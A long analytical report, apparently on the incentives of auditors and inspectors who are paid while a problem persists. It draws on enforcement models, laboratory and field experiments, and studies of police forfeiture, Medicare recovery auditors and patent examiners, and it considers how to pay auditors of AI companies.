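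Doubling the fine reduces offending at any given level of effort. At *p* = 0.2, the number of offenders drops from 80 to 60. But offending also falls faster as effort rises, so detections now peak at *p* = 0.25, and the paymaster cannot induce more effort than that. Half the population offends at the new peak, as it did at the old one. This exact cancellation depends on how people's gains from offending are distributed. Buechel and Muehlheusser show that under other distributions, a higher fine can even raise the lowest level of offending the paymaster can achieve.

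### Inspectors who want the problem gone

Many inspectors work harder than their pay would justify, and Buechel and Muehlheusser extend the model to include inspectors who dislike offending for its own sake. Suppose, still with 100 people and a fine of 1, that effort costs the inspector 100*p*², so certain detection would cost 100. An inspector who cares only about money and receives a fee of 1 per detection sets *p* at 0.25. Tripling the fee raises *p* to 0.375, and no fee can raise it above 0.5.

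Suppose that each offence bothers the inspector as much as losing 1.5 would. With no fee, this inspector sets *p* at 0.75 and only 25 people offend. A fee of 1 per detection lowers *p* to 0.625, and offending rises to 37.5. The fee rewards detections, and an inspector already beyond the peak makes more of them by lowering *p*. Detections rise from about 19 to 23, so the paymaster might well conclude that the fee is working.

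In this model, such an inspector would work harder if each detection carried a small charge instead of a reward. But no payment in the model can persuade a highly motivated inspector to reduce effort below the peak, so minor offences like bad parking may attract far more enforcement than they deserve.

The employer usually doesn't know which kind of inspector it has hired. Buechel and Muehlheusser suggest finding out by changing the cost of monitoring. If new equipment makes detection cheaper, both kinds will monitor more, but detections will rise under the inspector who cares about money and fall under the one who wants to reduce offending. A fall in detections would therefore suggest the second kind, provided nothing else had changed.

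### A fee that lasts as long as the problem

These models cover a single period, while a police monitor or an inspectorate may keep its job for decades. The numbers in the following example are invented for this report. Suppose an auditor earns 100 a year for as long as a problem lasts, values money a year away at 90% of its face value, and could end the problem this year without extra effort. Ending it would mean giving up future fees worth 900 today, made up of 90 for next year, 81 for the year after, and so on. A sponsor who relied on money alone would have to offer a bonus of more than nine years' pay to get the auditor to end the problem.

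Now suppose there is a 50% chance each year that the auditor is replaced, whatever it does. Next year's fee is then worth 45, the following year's about 20, and the whole stream about 82, so a bonus of less than one year's pay would be enough. A fixed term has a similar effect. In the first year of a five-year contract that can't be renewed, the remaining fees are worth about 310, and in the last year the auditor has no future fees to lose.

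An auditor who can find other work gains less if the problem persists. If the auditor could earn 60 a year elsewhere once the problem ended, its persistence would be worth 360 to the auditor instead of 900. Specialists with few other openings have the most to lose from a solution, and so do people whose position depends on an unsolved problem for other reasons, such as the politicians in a Colombian study who need an enemy.

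Frequent replacement reduces expertise. With a 50% yearly turnover, half of all years begin with a new auditor. If ending the problem takes three years of continuous work, only one auditor in four will stay long enough to do it, and the problem could persist without anyone benefiting from it. This would be a serious drawback in auditing artificial intelligence, where Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, expect technical audits to need the kind of specific talent and experience that the large AI companies have. The low figure of 82 also depends on the auditee having no say in the replacement. If it did, rotation would reduce the auditor's dependence on the problem but increase its dependence on the auditee.

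### Paying the auditors of AI companies

Bova et al. modelled 50 auditors and 50 AI companies under two ways of paying the auditors. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good testing tools. Investing lowers an auditor's payoff by 1 but lets it detect unsafe development 60% of the time, while auditors that don't invest detect nothing. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before deciding whether to develop safely. The interesting cases are those in which a company left to itself would cut corners to reach the market first, although safe development would be better for society.

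Under the scheme Bova et al. call Adversarial Incentives, an auditor earns 1.2 for each unsafe company it catches. A good auditor deters the company, catches nobody and loses 1. A poor auditor also catches nobody but has spent nothing, so auditors stop investing and companies return to unsafe practices. Deterrence is stronger here than in Buechel and Muehlheusser's example, where an inspector could still earn an income by allowing half the population to offend.

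Under Vigilant Incentives, the government pays every auditor 1.2 and takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe conduct by a company. Good auditors keep the payment and have a net gain of 0.2, while poor auditors who are caught end with nothing. An auditor therefore earns as much from a safe industry as from a dangerous one it has policed well, which removes most of the auditor's dependence on the problem it audits.

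Bova et al. simulated the effects of these incentives by having auditors and companies gradually imitate their most successful peers. Under the bounties, practically no auditor invested. Under the vigilant scheme many did, but not all, because auditors sometimes grew complacent once companies behaved, and unsafe development then returned. Paying a fifth of the money as bounties ruined the scheme, while paying a tenth did little harm. Reducing the number of auditors to ten made no difference, but reducing the number of companies to ten weakened the benefits, which is a concern for the most advanced AI models because only a few companies develop them.

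The vigilant scheme works because the government eventually learns about failures that the auditor missed, which the paymaster in Buechel and Muehlheusser's model cannot do. Bova et al. accept that the scheme requires the government to monitor AI companies closely. If a failure could stay hidden for years, a careless auditor would keep the payment, and the scheme's advantage over bounties would shrink.

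The model also leaves out false findings. Bova et al. warn separately that bounties could lead auditors to fake or exaggerate unsafe behaviour, especially when companies are trying to be safe and there is little to catch. They see the same risk in a reputation system that rates auditors highest for exposing failures, if those ratings bring in future work. But the vigilant scheme could encourage over-reporting too, because an auditor who loses money for every miss and nothing for a false alarm has good reason to flag anything doubtful. A government using the scheme would need to check the alarms as well.

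### What has to be true for these results to hold

The results of the enforcement models depend on people knowing the chance of detection and responding to it. Buechel and Muehlheusser give an example in which 84% of the population would offend even if detection were certain. Detections then keep rising with effort instead of peaking, and the paymaster can buy as much monitoring as it wants. Something similar would be true of a factory whose violations come from worn-out machinery that the owner cannot afford to replace. Paying inspectors for each violation they find could work quite well there, because finding more violations would not reduce how many occur.

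Detection must also lead to a penalty. An auditor that can only publish reports deters fewer people, so it reduces the problem less and puts less of its own income at risk.

Another assumption is that the paymaster cannot see how many offenders there are, and it is the easiest to change. A reliable survey of the population would show whether 16 detections came from 20 offenders or from 80. Buechel and Muehlheusser point to German states that introduced statewide school tests so that they no longer had to judge schools by the grades teachers awarded. Someone other than the inspector has to do the measuring, or the inspector could adjust the result in the same way as the count of detections.

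A repeated fee gives an auditor reason to hold back a remedy only if the auditor knows how to end the problem and the sponsor would notice that it had ended and stop paying. Auditors are often unsure whether a remedy will work, and a sponsor may keep paying for years after a problem has gone, in case it returns. Both reduce what the auditor gains by holding back.

Most of this literature also assumes that offenders don't care who receives the fine. Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Fines as enforcers’ rewards or as a transfer to society at large?*, tested this in a laboratory game. One player could spend 50 points for a 50% chance of catching a second player who took points from a third, and the fine of 250 points went either to the enforcer or to a charity. With the odds and the fine held constant, the threat of a fine was a slightly stronger deterrent when the enforcer would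 receive it. The reward also led more players to spend points on enforcement, especially those who had scored low on a morality questionnaire. Enforcers in this game could punish only the guilty. In an earlier experiment by Xiao, which Baumann and colleagues discuss, enforcers could also profit by punishing honest players, and punishment influenced behaviour much less.

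## Experiments on inspectors, auditors and sellers of repairs

Inspectors have to decide how hard to look for violations and whether borderline cases qualify. Economic models of enforcement usually cover only the first decision and assume that inspectors recognise a violation when they see one. Psychologists have found that people become more likely to include borderline cases once clear ones become rare, which can inflate a count of violations even if nobody gains from a higher count.

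### Judging a problem that is becoming rarer

In 2018 Levari, Gilbert and colleagues published *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, a set of seven experiments with a total of 342 Harvard students. In the first, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and half of the first 200 came from the blue end. For some students, the share of dots from the blue end then fell in steps to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. For the other students, the share stayed at half, and their answers did not change.

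The same thing happened when the experimenters announced that blue dots would become less common, and when the drop was sudden. When blue dots became more common, the students grew stricter about what counted as blue. Another 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and they counted milder faces as threatening once the menacing ones became rare.

The last experiment comes closest to auditing. In it, 84 students approved or rejected research proposals, as members of an ethics board would. The experimenters had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching, tell them it relieves itching, and record their reaction. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

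This could distort an inspector's figures. Suppose an inspector finds 100 serious violations and 100 borderline cases a year, and reports all of the serious ones and 20 of the borderline ones, for a total of 120. Reforms then reduce the serious violations to 10 but leave the number of borderline cases unchanged. By the old standard, the inspector would now report 30 cases. If the inspector has started to report half of the borderline cases, the total is 60, so the problem seems to have halved even though serious violations have fallen by 90%.

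This is over-reporting, but the inspector gains nothing from it and may not notice it. Students with no budget to protect stretched their definitions in much the same way, so an agency that does this after a success may not be protecting its budget. To show that the budget is the cause, a study would have to find that agencies with more funding to lose stretch their definitions further.

Levari and colleagues take no position on whether widening a concept is good or bad. A shopper who finds few yellow bananas is right to accept speckled ones, and an ethics board that no longer receives appalling proposals may be right to spend its time on doubtful ones. But the board would be wrong to compare its rejections with those of earlier years as if its standard had stayed the same.

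The finding that people widen a concept even when paid not to is weaker than it sounds. In an experiment with 91 students, the experimenters asked some of those who saw fewer blue dots to judge each colour the same way throughout. They made the same request of others and promised $10 to each of the five most consistent participants. Compared with students who received neither the request nor the bonus, the estimated shift was somewhat larger with the request alone and about 30% smaller with both. The incentive was small, so a larger reward might have done more, although people can only correct a drift in their standards if they notice it.

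Later studies suggest that the effect varies considerably with the subject. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) asked 138 students in Germany whether behaviours in short descriptions were signs of mental illness. The students applied the label more freely when clear signs of illness became rare, but the effect was small (an odds ratio of 1.66, where 1 means no effect). The study had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Speerforck and colleagues call for a replication. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss research by Devine and colleagues in which people's judgements of body size shifted for women but not for men.

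Albrecht and Spektor also describe a 2022 study by Levari in which the effect shrank or vanished when the rarer category came to include a wider range of examples, perhaps because people judge each case by where it falls among the cases they have recently seen. If so, inspectors who occasionally review an extreme case from the past might keep a steadier standard, although someone would need to test this on inspectors.

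### Inspectors who learn whether they were right

The students in Levari's experiments never found out whether their answers were correct. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task online with 51 people in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. Each person did it twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without, and the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% each time. Without feedback, people called more of the dots blue, as in the earlier experiments, but with feedback they called fewer of them blue. A second experiment, in which 48 people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, gave similar results, except that people who did the version with feedback first did not widen their category when they then did it without feedback.

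Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback changes what people correct for. Someone who keeps answering "not blue" without feedback may suspect that they have become too strict, and relax their standard. If the same person gets feedback, they learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because most of the dots are not blue, and they become stricter.

Rarity can therefore also cause under-reporting, again without any financial stake. Psychologists had known this for years from search tasks such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications and found that people need considerably more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, and immediate feedback made it larger. In some experiments, people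 missed about 10% of common targets but 30% to 40% of rare ones. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the true average is probably lower.

An auditor searching thousands of records for rare fraud is much like a baggage screener and will probably miss some of it. An auditor deciding whether visible but doubtful conduct counts as a violation is more like Levari's students. Many audits involve both tasks, so both errors could occur in the same report.

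Experience reduces these effects in some studies but not in others. In *Hip fracture or not*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023) showed doctors and medical students 50 hip X-rays, of which either 80% or 20% had fractures. When fractures were rare, specialists who regularly dealt with them became stricter, and their false alarms fell from 25% to 22%. Other participants became more lenient, and their false alarms rose from 28% to 30%. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.04), and neither group's change was significant on its own.

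*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) compared how well 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists, spotted abnormal blood cells. With feedback, both groups became stricter about calling a cell abnormal as abnormal cells became rarer, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, similarly found that without feedback, what participants counted as abnormal widened weakly at most. It found no sign that expertise mattered, though its measure of expertise was crude.

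Together, these results suggest that people widen a concept mainly when its boundary is vague, as with "blue" or "unethical", and much less when they have a clearer standard to check against. An auditor who measures smoke against a legal limit should therefore be less likely to widen what counts as a problem than one who judges whether a workplace culture is healthy.

Auditors can rarely get the feedback that volunteers receive in a laboratory. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff checking identity cards, points out that nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. The feedback auditors do get probably comes largely from companies that dispute a finding, which would tend to make auditors demand too much evidence and so under-report. For medical screening, Lyu, Levari and colleagues discuss slipping in a few cases with known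 answers and telling the expert the result at once. They caution that nobody yet knows how well such occasional feedback works.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Money distorted audits far more plainly in the Indian state of Gujarat. A court created an auditing scheme there in 1996 because government inspections had failed to control industrial pollution. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. The rules already contained several safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

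The safeguards did not work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) when 59% actually did, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the project. They reported readings just below the limit for nearly three quarters of plants, when only 19% belonged in that range. Such a reading kept the client out of trouble and presumably looked more believable than a very clean one.

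Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 plants, selected at random. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, rather than letting the plant choose, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed closely with these checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

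Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the standard. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

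This is strong evidence about client dependence, since the experiment changed auditors' payoffs while the problem stayed much the same. Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so it is less clear which mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because an auditor who was paid better but not rechecked could still take bribes, and one who was rechecked but not randomly assigned would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. The accuracy bonus, added a year later, seems to have helped further, but the evidence for this is not experimental.

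The auditors did not start exaggerating pollution when they stopped depending on the plants. On average, auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.3 standard deviations below the level that the rechecks found. The reform raised their readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, which closed at least half of the gap but not all of it. But these auditors had little reason to exaggerate, unlike an inspector paid per detection. A plant needed an audit because of what it produced and how much waste water it discharged, whether or not it broke the limits, so auditors would still have had work if Gujarat had been cleaner. The accuracy bonus should also have discouraged inflated readings.

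3ie, an organisation that helped to fund the study, says local conditions also contributed to the result: Gujarat's history of court supervision, its active citizens, and wide agreement, even among industries and auditors, that the old system was failing. The result could have been weaker with a regulator that ignored audit reports or an industry determined to keep its own auditors. Anyone who proposes assigning auditors to AI companies in the same way has to consider both possibilities.

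### Experts who sell the repair

Mechanics, dentists and other experts often diagnose a problem and then charge to fix it. Economists call their services *credence goods*, because the customer may not know even afterwards whether the work was necessary. These experts profit from each problem they find, as an inspector on a contingent fee does, so one would expect them to report too many. Researchers can test this by sending in customers whose needs they already know.

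For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues had assistants take 348 taxi rides in Athens, posing as locals, as Greeks from elsewhere or as foreigners. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed unfamiliar with the city. Passengers who seemed unfamiliar with local fares were about 15 percentage points more likely to receive a manipulated bill. A detour is real but unnecessary work, while a false bill charges for something the driver never provided. An auditor could similarly run needless checks or report violations that never happened.

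Sellers may treat customers even worse when someone else pays. For *Insurance Coverage of Customers Induces Dishonesty of Sellers in Markets for Credence Goods* (2016), Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter took computers with a known fault to repair shops in Austria. The average bill was about €70 when the customer didn't mention insurance, and more than 80% higher when the customer said insurance would cover it. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and inflated working hours.

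When a third party paid them, the auditors in Gujarat became more honest but the repair shops became less honest. The auditors received a flat fee and faced rechecks, while the shops could decide how much work to bill. Having someone other than the auditee pay may therefore reduce under-reporting but still allow padding if the auditor decides how much work to bill.

The closest parallel to an auditor who is short of work comes from dentistry. In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in the Zurich area. Fifty of them (28%) recommended at least one filling. Dentists with spare capacity did so more often, as one would expect if people find more problems when they need the income.

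But the experimenters could not randomly assign how busy each dentist was. Some dentists may have been less busy because patients had learned to avoid them. The dentists who recommended fillings also disagreed about which teeth to fill, naming 13 different ones between them. Deliberate overselling could produce that pattern, but so could poor diagnosis or a sincere preference for early treatment. Most dentists did not recommend a filling, although they too would have earned more from one.

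Auditors should be less tempted to exaggerate problems if they cannot sell the repairs. A dentist earns money directly from a false diagnosis, whereas an auditor on a flat fee gains from exaggeration only if it leads to more audits later. This supports the ban on selling repairs that Kalkar and colleagues propose for organisations that verify AI systems. The ban would remove one reason to over-report, but the verifiers would still need companies to hire them again.

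### Problems that experts could end

All of these experiments measured what people found, reported or billed. None gave an expert the means to end a problem permanently and then checked whether the expert did so. The computer shops, for instance, might have left a fault half repaired so that the customer would return, but the researchers compared bills for a single visit.

A laboratory experiment on non-completion would be fairly easy to design. Participants could look after a faulty system that they knew how to repair. Some, chosen at random, would be paid for each round in which the fault remained, while the others would be paid the same amount every round whether or not it was repaired. If the first group took longer to repair the fault, the likely reason would be how they were paid, because the groups were assigned at random.

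It would be much harder to know whether the result applied to a career. A volunteer who ends the task early gives up a few euros, while a fifty-year-old specialist would have to start again in another field. A laboratory experiment might therefore understate the temptation. It might also overstate it, because volunteers don't have to face the victims of the problem, or colleagues who know that a remedy exists. Even the Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that this gave auditors less reason to protect their place in the scheme.

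Experiments are even less suited to testing the claim that alarmist organisations outlast candid ones. That process could take decades, and researchers cannot randomise which agencies a legislature abolishes, so the evidence has to come from records of agencies that closed and those that survived.

Field experiments also work best when researchers already know the solution to the problem. The Austrian researchers knew exactly what was wrong with their computers, so they could tell which parts were unnecessary. Nobody knew the Oakland police department's problems that well, so nobody could say how many years a monitor with no stake in the outcome would have needed.

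## What payment records and enforcement data show

Outside the laboratory, economists have looked for signs of non-completion in the records of Colombia's civil war. Others have used arrests, hospital bills and the careers of officials to study how enforcers respond to money. None of these researchers could assign incentives at random, so they compared otherwise similar places or people with different incentives. The reliability of the results depends mostly on how good those comparisons are.

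### A president who needed an enemy

*The Need for Enemies* (Fergusson, Robinson and colleagues, 2016) models a president who is better than any rival at defeating a rebel group. The president, the rival and the voters all want peace. But only voters with rebels nearby have a reason to keep the president, and voters cannot commit in advance to rewarding a politician for a finished job. The president therefore loses some support wherever the rebels are defeated. The rival, if in office, would attack everywhere, because voters near any surviving rebels would have a reason to prefer someone better at defeating them.

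In an invented example, the president's attacks succeed 60% of the time and the rival's 30%, and this gap gives the president a 65% chance of re-election if the rebels survive everywhere. Attacking everywhere lowers the chance to 56%, because the president keeps an advantage only in the 40% of places where the attack fails. If the rebels then weaken and the success rates rise to 80% and 40%, the chance of re-election is 70% without an attack and 54% with one. An attack is now more likely to bring peace, but it lowers the president's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points instead of 9. A president who values office enough will therefore fight less when attacks become more likely to succeed, especially in places where policy affects the most votes.

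Álvaro Uribe won Colombia's presidency in 2002 on a promise to fight the FARC guerrillas, who had murdered his father. Between March and July 2008, the army killed the FARC leader Raúl Reyes, the group's founder died of natural causes, and soldiers rescued its best-known hostage, the politician Ingrid Betancourt. Defections rose from about 184 a month to 254.

Fergusson and colleagues used the televised council meetings Uribe held in a different municipality each week to find out where he thought he could win the most votes. He had visited 95 of the 917 municipalities in their data before the first blow. The table shows how often the government attacked or clashed with guerrillas, per day and per 1,000 municipalities, in the year before and the year after the blows.

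| Municipalities | Before | After | Fall | Fall in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visited by Uribe | 4.21 | 1.52 | 2.69 | 64 |
| Not visited | 1.87 | 0.65 | 1.22 | 65 |

Military activity fell by more than twice as much in the places Uribe had visited, as the model predicts. The difference remained when Fergusson and colleagues adjusted for geography and region. They found no such difference a year earlier, or after two failed rescue attempts in 2003, and guerrilla attacks did not fall significantly more in the visited places.

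The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation. If a weakened FARC gave the army about two thirds less to do everywhere, the places with the most fighting before would show the largest absolute drop, whatever Uribe wanted. Fergusson and colleagues acknowledge that the two percentages are similar. They reply that their result also holds for the logarithm of one plus the activity rate, a common way to measure proportional change when many values are zero. But for rates as small as 0.004 a day, that logarithm is almost identical to the rate, so this check can hardly distinguish the two explanations. The comparison with the previous year doesn't help either, because there was no general fall in activity then.

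Uribe mostly visited populous municipalities, which may have changed differently over time from the rest. When Fergusson and colleagues allowed for this, the estimated difference shrank by about 30% and was no longer statistically significant for two of the three blows taken separately. They also could not entirely rule out that Uribe moved money from the army to welfare in places where he wanted votes. But guerrilla attacks fell by only 40% in the visited places, compared with 52% elsewhere, which favours their theory because it suggests the army slackened more there relative to rebel activity. The study makes non-completion plausible in this case but falls well short of proving it.

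Uribe also differed from most auditors in that he could order attacks, whereas many auditors can only write reports, and he had to worry about a rival at the next election. He was more like the head of an inspectorate with real powers who must persuade a legislature every year that the job still needs doing. The model implies that such a person can be most tempted to hold back near the end, when one more effort might finish the problem. *The Need for Enemies* cites a similar finding from West Bengal, where left-wing politicians who favoured land reform put it off in office because voters trusted them to carry it out later.

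The study's test of the army itself is closer to the situation of ordinary officials. Officers might want a war to continue because it brings promotions, and colonels have more promotions ahead of them than generals do. But after the blows, military activity fell about equally in areas under colonels and areas under generals. This is slight evidence against the idea that officers were prolonging the war for their careers, though generals may also have benefited from it.

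### Police who keep what they seize

A police department that keeps fines or confiscated property earns money from each offence it pursues. Many American departments can do this through civil forfeiture, which lets them take cash or cars they suspect are linked to crime. Owners often have to sue to get their property back. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) reports that fines and forfeitures equalled 15% of police operating costs on average in 2012. One Missouri police chief described forfeiture money as "pennies from heaven" that buy "a toy or something that you need".

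Makowsky and colleagues expected the money to influence which offences the police pursue. The police don't control how many burglaries victims report or how many homicides occur. But far more people use drugs than the police could arrest, so drug arrests depend largely on how hard officers look. Drug dealers also tend to carry cash.

Makowsky and colleagues studied 31 million arrests by 4,874 departments in 36 states between 2002 and 2012. A local government with a budget deficit has more reason to press its police for revenue, but it may also have to cut policing. The researchers therefore compared the effect of deficits in 31 states where police could keep at least half of what they seized with the effect in the other five. They found that where police could keep the proceeds, deficits increased drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people more, or reduced them less, than in the other states.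 They did not find this difference for white people. They suggest that street dealing is easier to detect than dealing in private homes, and that poorer defendants are less able to contest an arrest or a seizure.

The paper's estimates suggest that the prospect of seizures protected drug policing from cuts rather than expanded it, though the paper describes the result as an increase in arrests. In the five states where police could not keep the proceeds, a deficit of 10% of spending was associated with about 12% fewer drug arrests of Black people. In the other 31 states, a deficit of that size made almost no difference to those arrests. The comparison depends heavily on the five states, which may have responded to deficits differently for reasons unrelated to forfeiture.

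Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski (2017), in *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives*, found a larger effect when they studied a 1984 change in the law that let local police share the proceeds of seizures made jointly with federal agencies. The change made the most difference in states whose own laws had let police keep little. Drug arrests rose by about 37% after the change. Road deaths also rose, apparently because officers spent less time on traffic, but reported crime fell by about 17% where the new law let police keep more. The obvious alternative explanation is that the crack epidemic and the federal campaign against drugs, both growing at the time, affected some states more than others.

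Traffic policing in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan offers a cleaner comparison, because a rule there made the province's share of traffic fines 75% lower in towns that had more than 500 people in 1996 than in smaller towns. Towns just above and just below this arbitrary line should otherwise have been very similar. *Fiscal Incentives in LE* (2020) found more accidents and injuries in the towns just above it, where the province earned less. Drivers just below the line, however, had fewer days to pay their fines and more often paid late, which exposed them to extra fees and suspended licences. Another rule that took effect at the same population size could also explain these differences.

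In these studies of problem dependence, the clearest harm is to work that brings in no revenue. *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* (Goldstein, Sances and You, 2020) reported that police solved a smaller share of violent and property crimes in cities that relied more on fines and fees. But financial trouble may lead cities both to rely on fines and to do weaker detective work.

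None of this shows that police let profitable offences continue to collect more from them later. The accident figures from Saskatchewan are evidence against it, since places where enforcement earned more had less of the harm it was meant to prevent. The police may have so many offenders left to catch that they are far from the point where an inspector paid per detection gains by holding back.

New Mexico abolished civil forfeiture in 2015 and ended the financial incentive in criminal forfeiture. Its crime and arrest rates did not change meaningfully afterwards compared with other states, according to the Institute for Justice's *Research Finds Forfeiture Does Not Reduce Crime*. The institute campaigns against forfeiture and cites the result as evidence that police do not need the money to fight crime. But the result weakens the claim that forfeiture money distorts police work, because arrests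 should have changed if the money had been driving many of them. The mix of offences could still have shifted without changing total arrests. In *Fighting Crime or Raising Revenue*, the institute found that forfeitures increase when local economies suffer, which suggests that budgets have some influence on seizures even if they have little on crime.

### Medicare's recovery auditors

Medicare, the US public health insurer for elderly and disabled people, pays private firms a share of the value of the billing errors they find. This gives the firms, called recovery auditors, an incentive to exaggerate errors and to keep hospitals making them. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) found that their work made one kind of error less common.

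Four firms audited hospital claims for Medicare, each in its own region of the country. They searched the claims with an algorithm, and a nurse or medical coder then checked the records of suspicious cases. Each firm kept 9% to 12.5% of the money Medicare recovered after any appeals. In 2011 Medicare let the firms look for medically unnecessary hospital stays, and their recoveries from hospitals rose from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in 2012. Most of the concern was about stays of two days or less, which were especially profitable for hospitals because Medicare generally paid a fixed amount per stay, regardless of length.

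Some firms audited much more than others, so Shi compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a regional border. One Oklahoma hospital had 1.44% of its admissions audited in 2011, while its neighbours across the border in Kansas averaged 5.42%. Shi measured how aggressively each firm audited by how much it audited other hospitals in the same state, to avoid confusing the effect of an audit with whatever had made a hospital a target.

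An increase of one percentage point in the share of admissions audited in 2011 lowered a hospital's admissions by 1.9% by 2012. Short stays fell by 4.6%, while longer stays barely changed. Medicare saved between $24 and $29 for each dollar it paid the auditors. About 89% of the $24 came from stays that hospitals no longer billed for, and the auditors earned nothing from those. Admissions stayed low in 2014 and 2015, even though Medicare had greatly reduced the audits by then. Shi suggests that a few years of intensive auditing might be enough, partly because hospitals had bought software that checks whether a patient needs admission.

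Neighbouring hospitals had followed similar trends before 2011, and the results held when Shi left out individual states, which makes it less likely that hospitals in the heavily audited regions were already changing. The savings would not be a benefit if hospitals had turned away patients who needed care, so Shi tested for this using a 2013 rule that protected stays spanning two midnights from these audits. Patients who reached the emergency department just after midnight were less likely to stay that long than those who arrived just before, so admitting them carried a higher risk of an audit.

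In Florida, the rule made hospitals 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit patients who arrived after midnight. Most of these patients stayed for observation instead of going home. They were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, even in the moderately ill group whose chance of admission fell by a quarter. The data did not include deaths, and a return visit is a rough measure of harm, but the audits seem mainly to have prevented stays of little value.

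Shi's figures suggest why the auditors did not hold back to protect their future income, even though they had a stake in wasteful hospital stays. A one-percentage-point increase in the audit rate meant about 46% more auditing but removed only about 5% of the short stays the firm could examine later. Those lost stays probably had a higher error rate than the rest, but the firm still had a strong incentive to audit more.

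Over-reporting is harder to rule out. Auditors found nothing wrong in 57% of their manual reviews in 2011, and in 6% they found that Medicare had paid too little, so they did not report an overpayment every time. But hospitals complained that auditors second-guessed reasonable medical decisions. The health department's inspector general reported in 2013 that providers had appealed only about 6% of the overpayments found in 2010 and 2011, but had won 44% of those appeals. The American Hospital Association's surveys, which covered the later dispute over short stays, found that hospitals appealed a large share of the findings and won most of the appeals that had been decided.

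Neither set of figures measures how many findings were wrong. Hospitals presumably appeal their strongest cases, so the success rate among appeals overstates the overall error rate. But appeals take time and money, and a hospital may accept a wrong finding when little is at stake. Counting only the findings that providers overturned gives an error rate below 3% in the inspector general's figures, which is probably too low. Many cases also depended on whether a doctor should have expected a patient to need a hospital bed, and competent reviewers can disagree about that.

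Medicare ended many of the disputes without deciding who was right. In August 2014 it offered to return part of the money to hospitals that dropped their appeals, and Shi's lower estimate assumes that it gave back 68% of what the auditors had reclaimed. The auditors had already received their fees, which they are supposed to lose when a hospital wins its appeal, so the settlements weakened the main protection against false findings. Medicare had by then paused the programme to consider the complaints, and when audits of hospital stays resumed in late 2015, the auditors had much less freedom. Their income shrank mainly because the organisations they audited objected, while there were still many errors to find.

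The audits also cost hospitals between $178 and $218 in administration for every $1,000 that Medicare saved, mostly in the first year. Even with this included, the contingent fee reduced the problem at a reasonable cost. But conditions were favourable, because errors were plentiful, hospitals could avoid them, and someone other than the auditor heard appeals.

### Officials who leave for industry

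Officials who regulate a company may later want to work for it, or for the law firms that defend it. In some jobs, this makes them lenient because they don't want to offend a future employer. In others, it makes them tougher because employers who need expert help will pay for a reputation for winning difficult cases.

US patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves protection, and many later join the firms that file applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms. The examiners were also generous to other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that they were weaker. These findings make it less likely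 that examiners simply end up at firms whose work they know well and rightly think is good.

This is client dependence at the level of the individual examiner, whose career may depend on an applicant's goodwill even though the patent office's budget doesn't. Rules that protect an auditing body's income would not remove the temptation.

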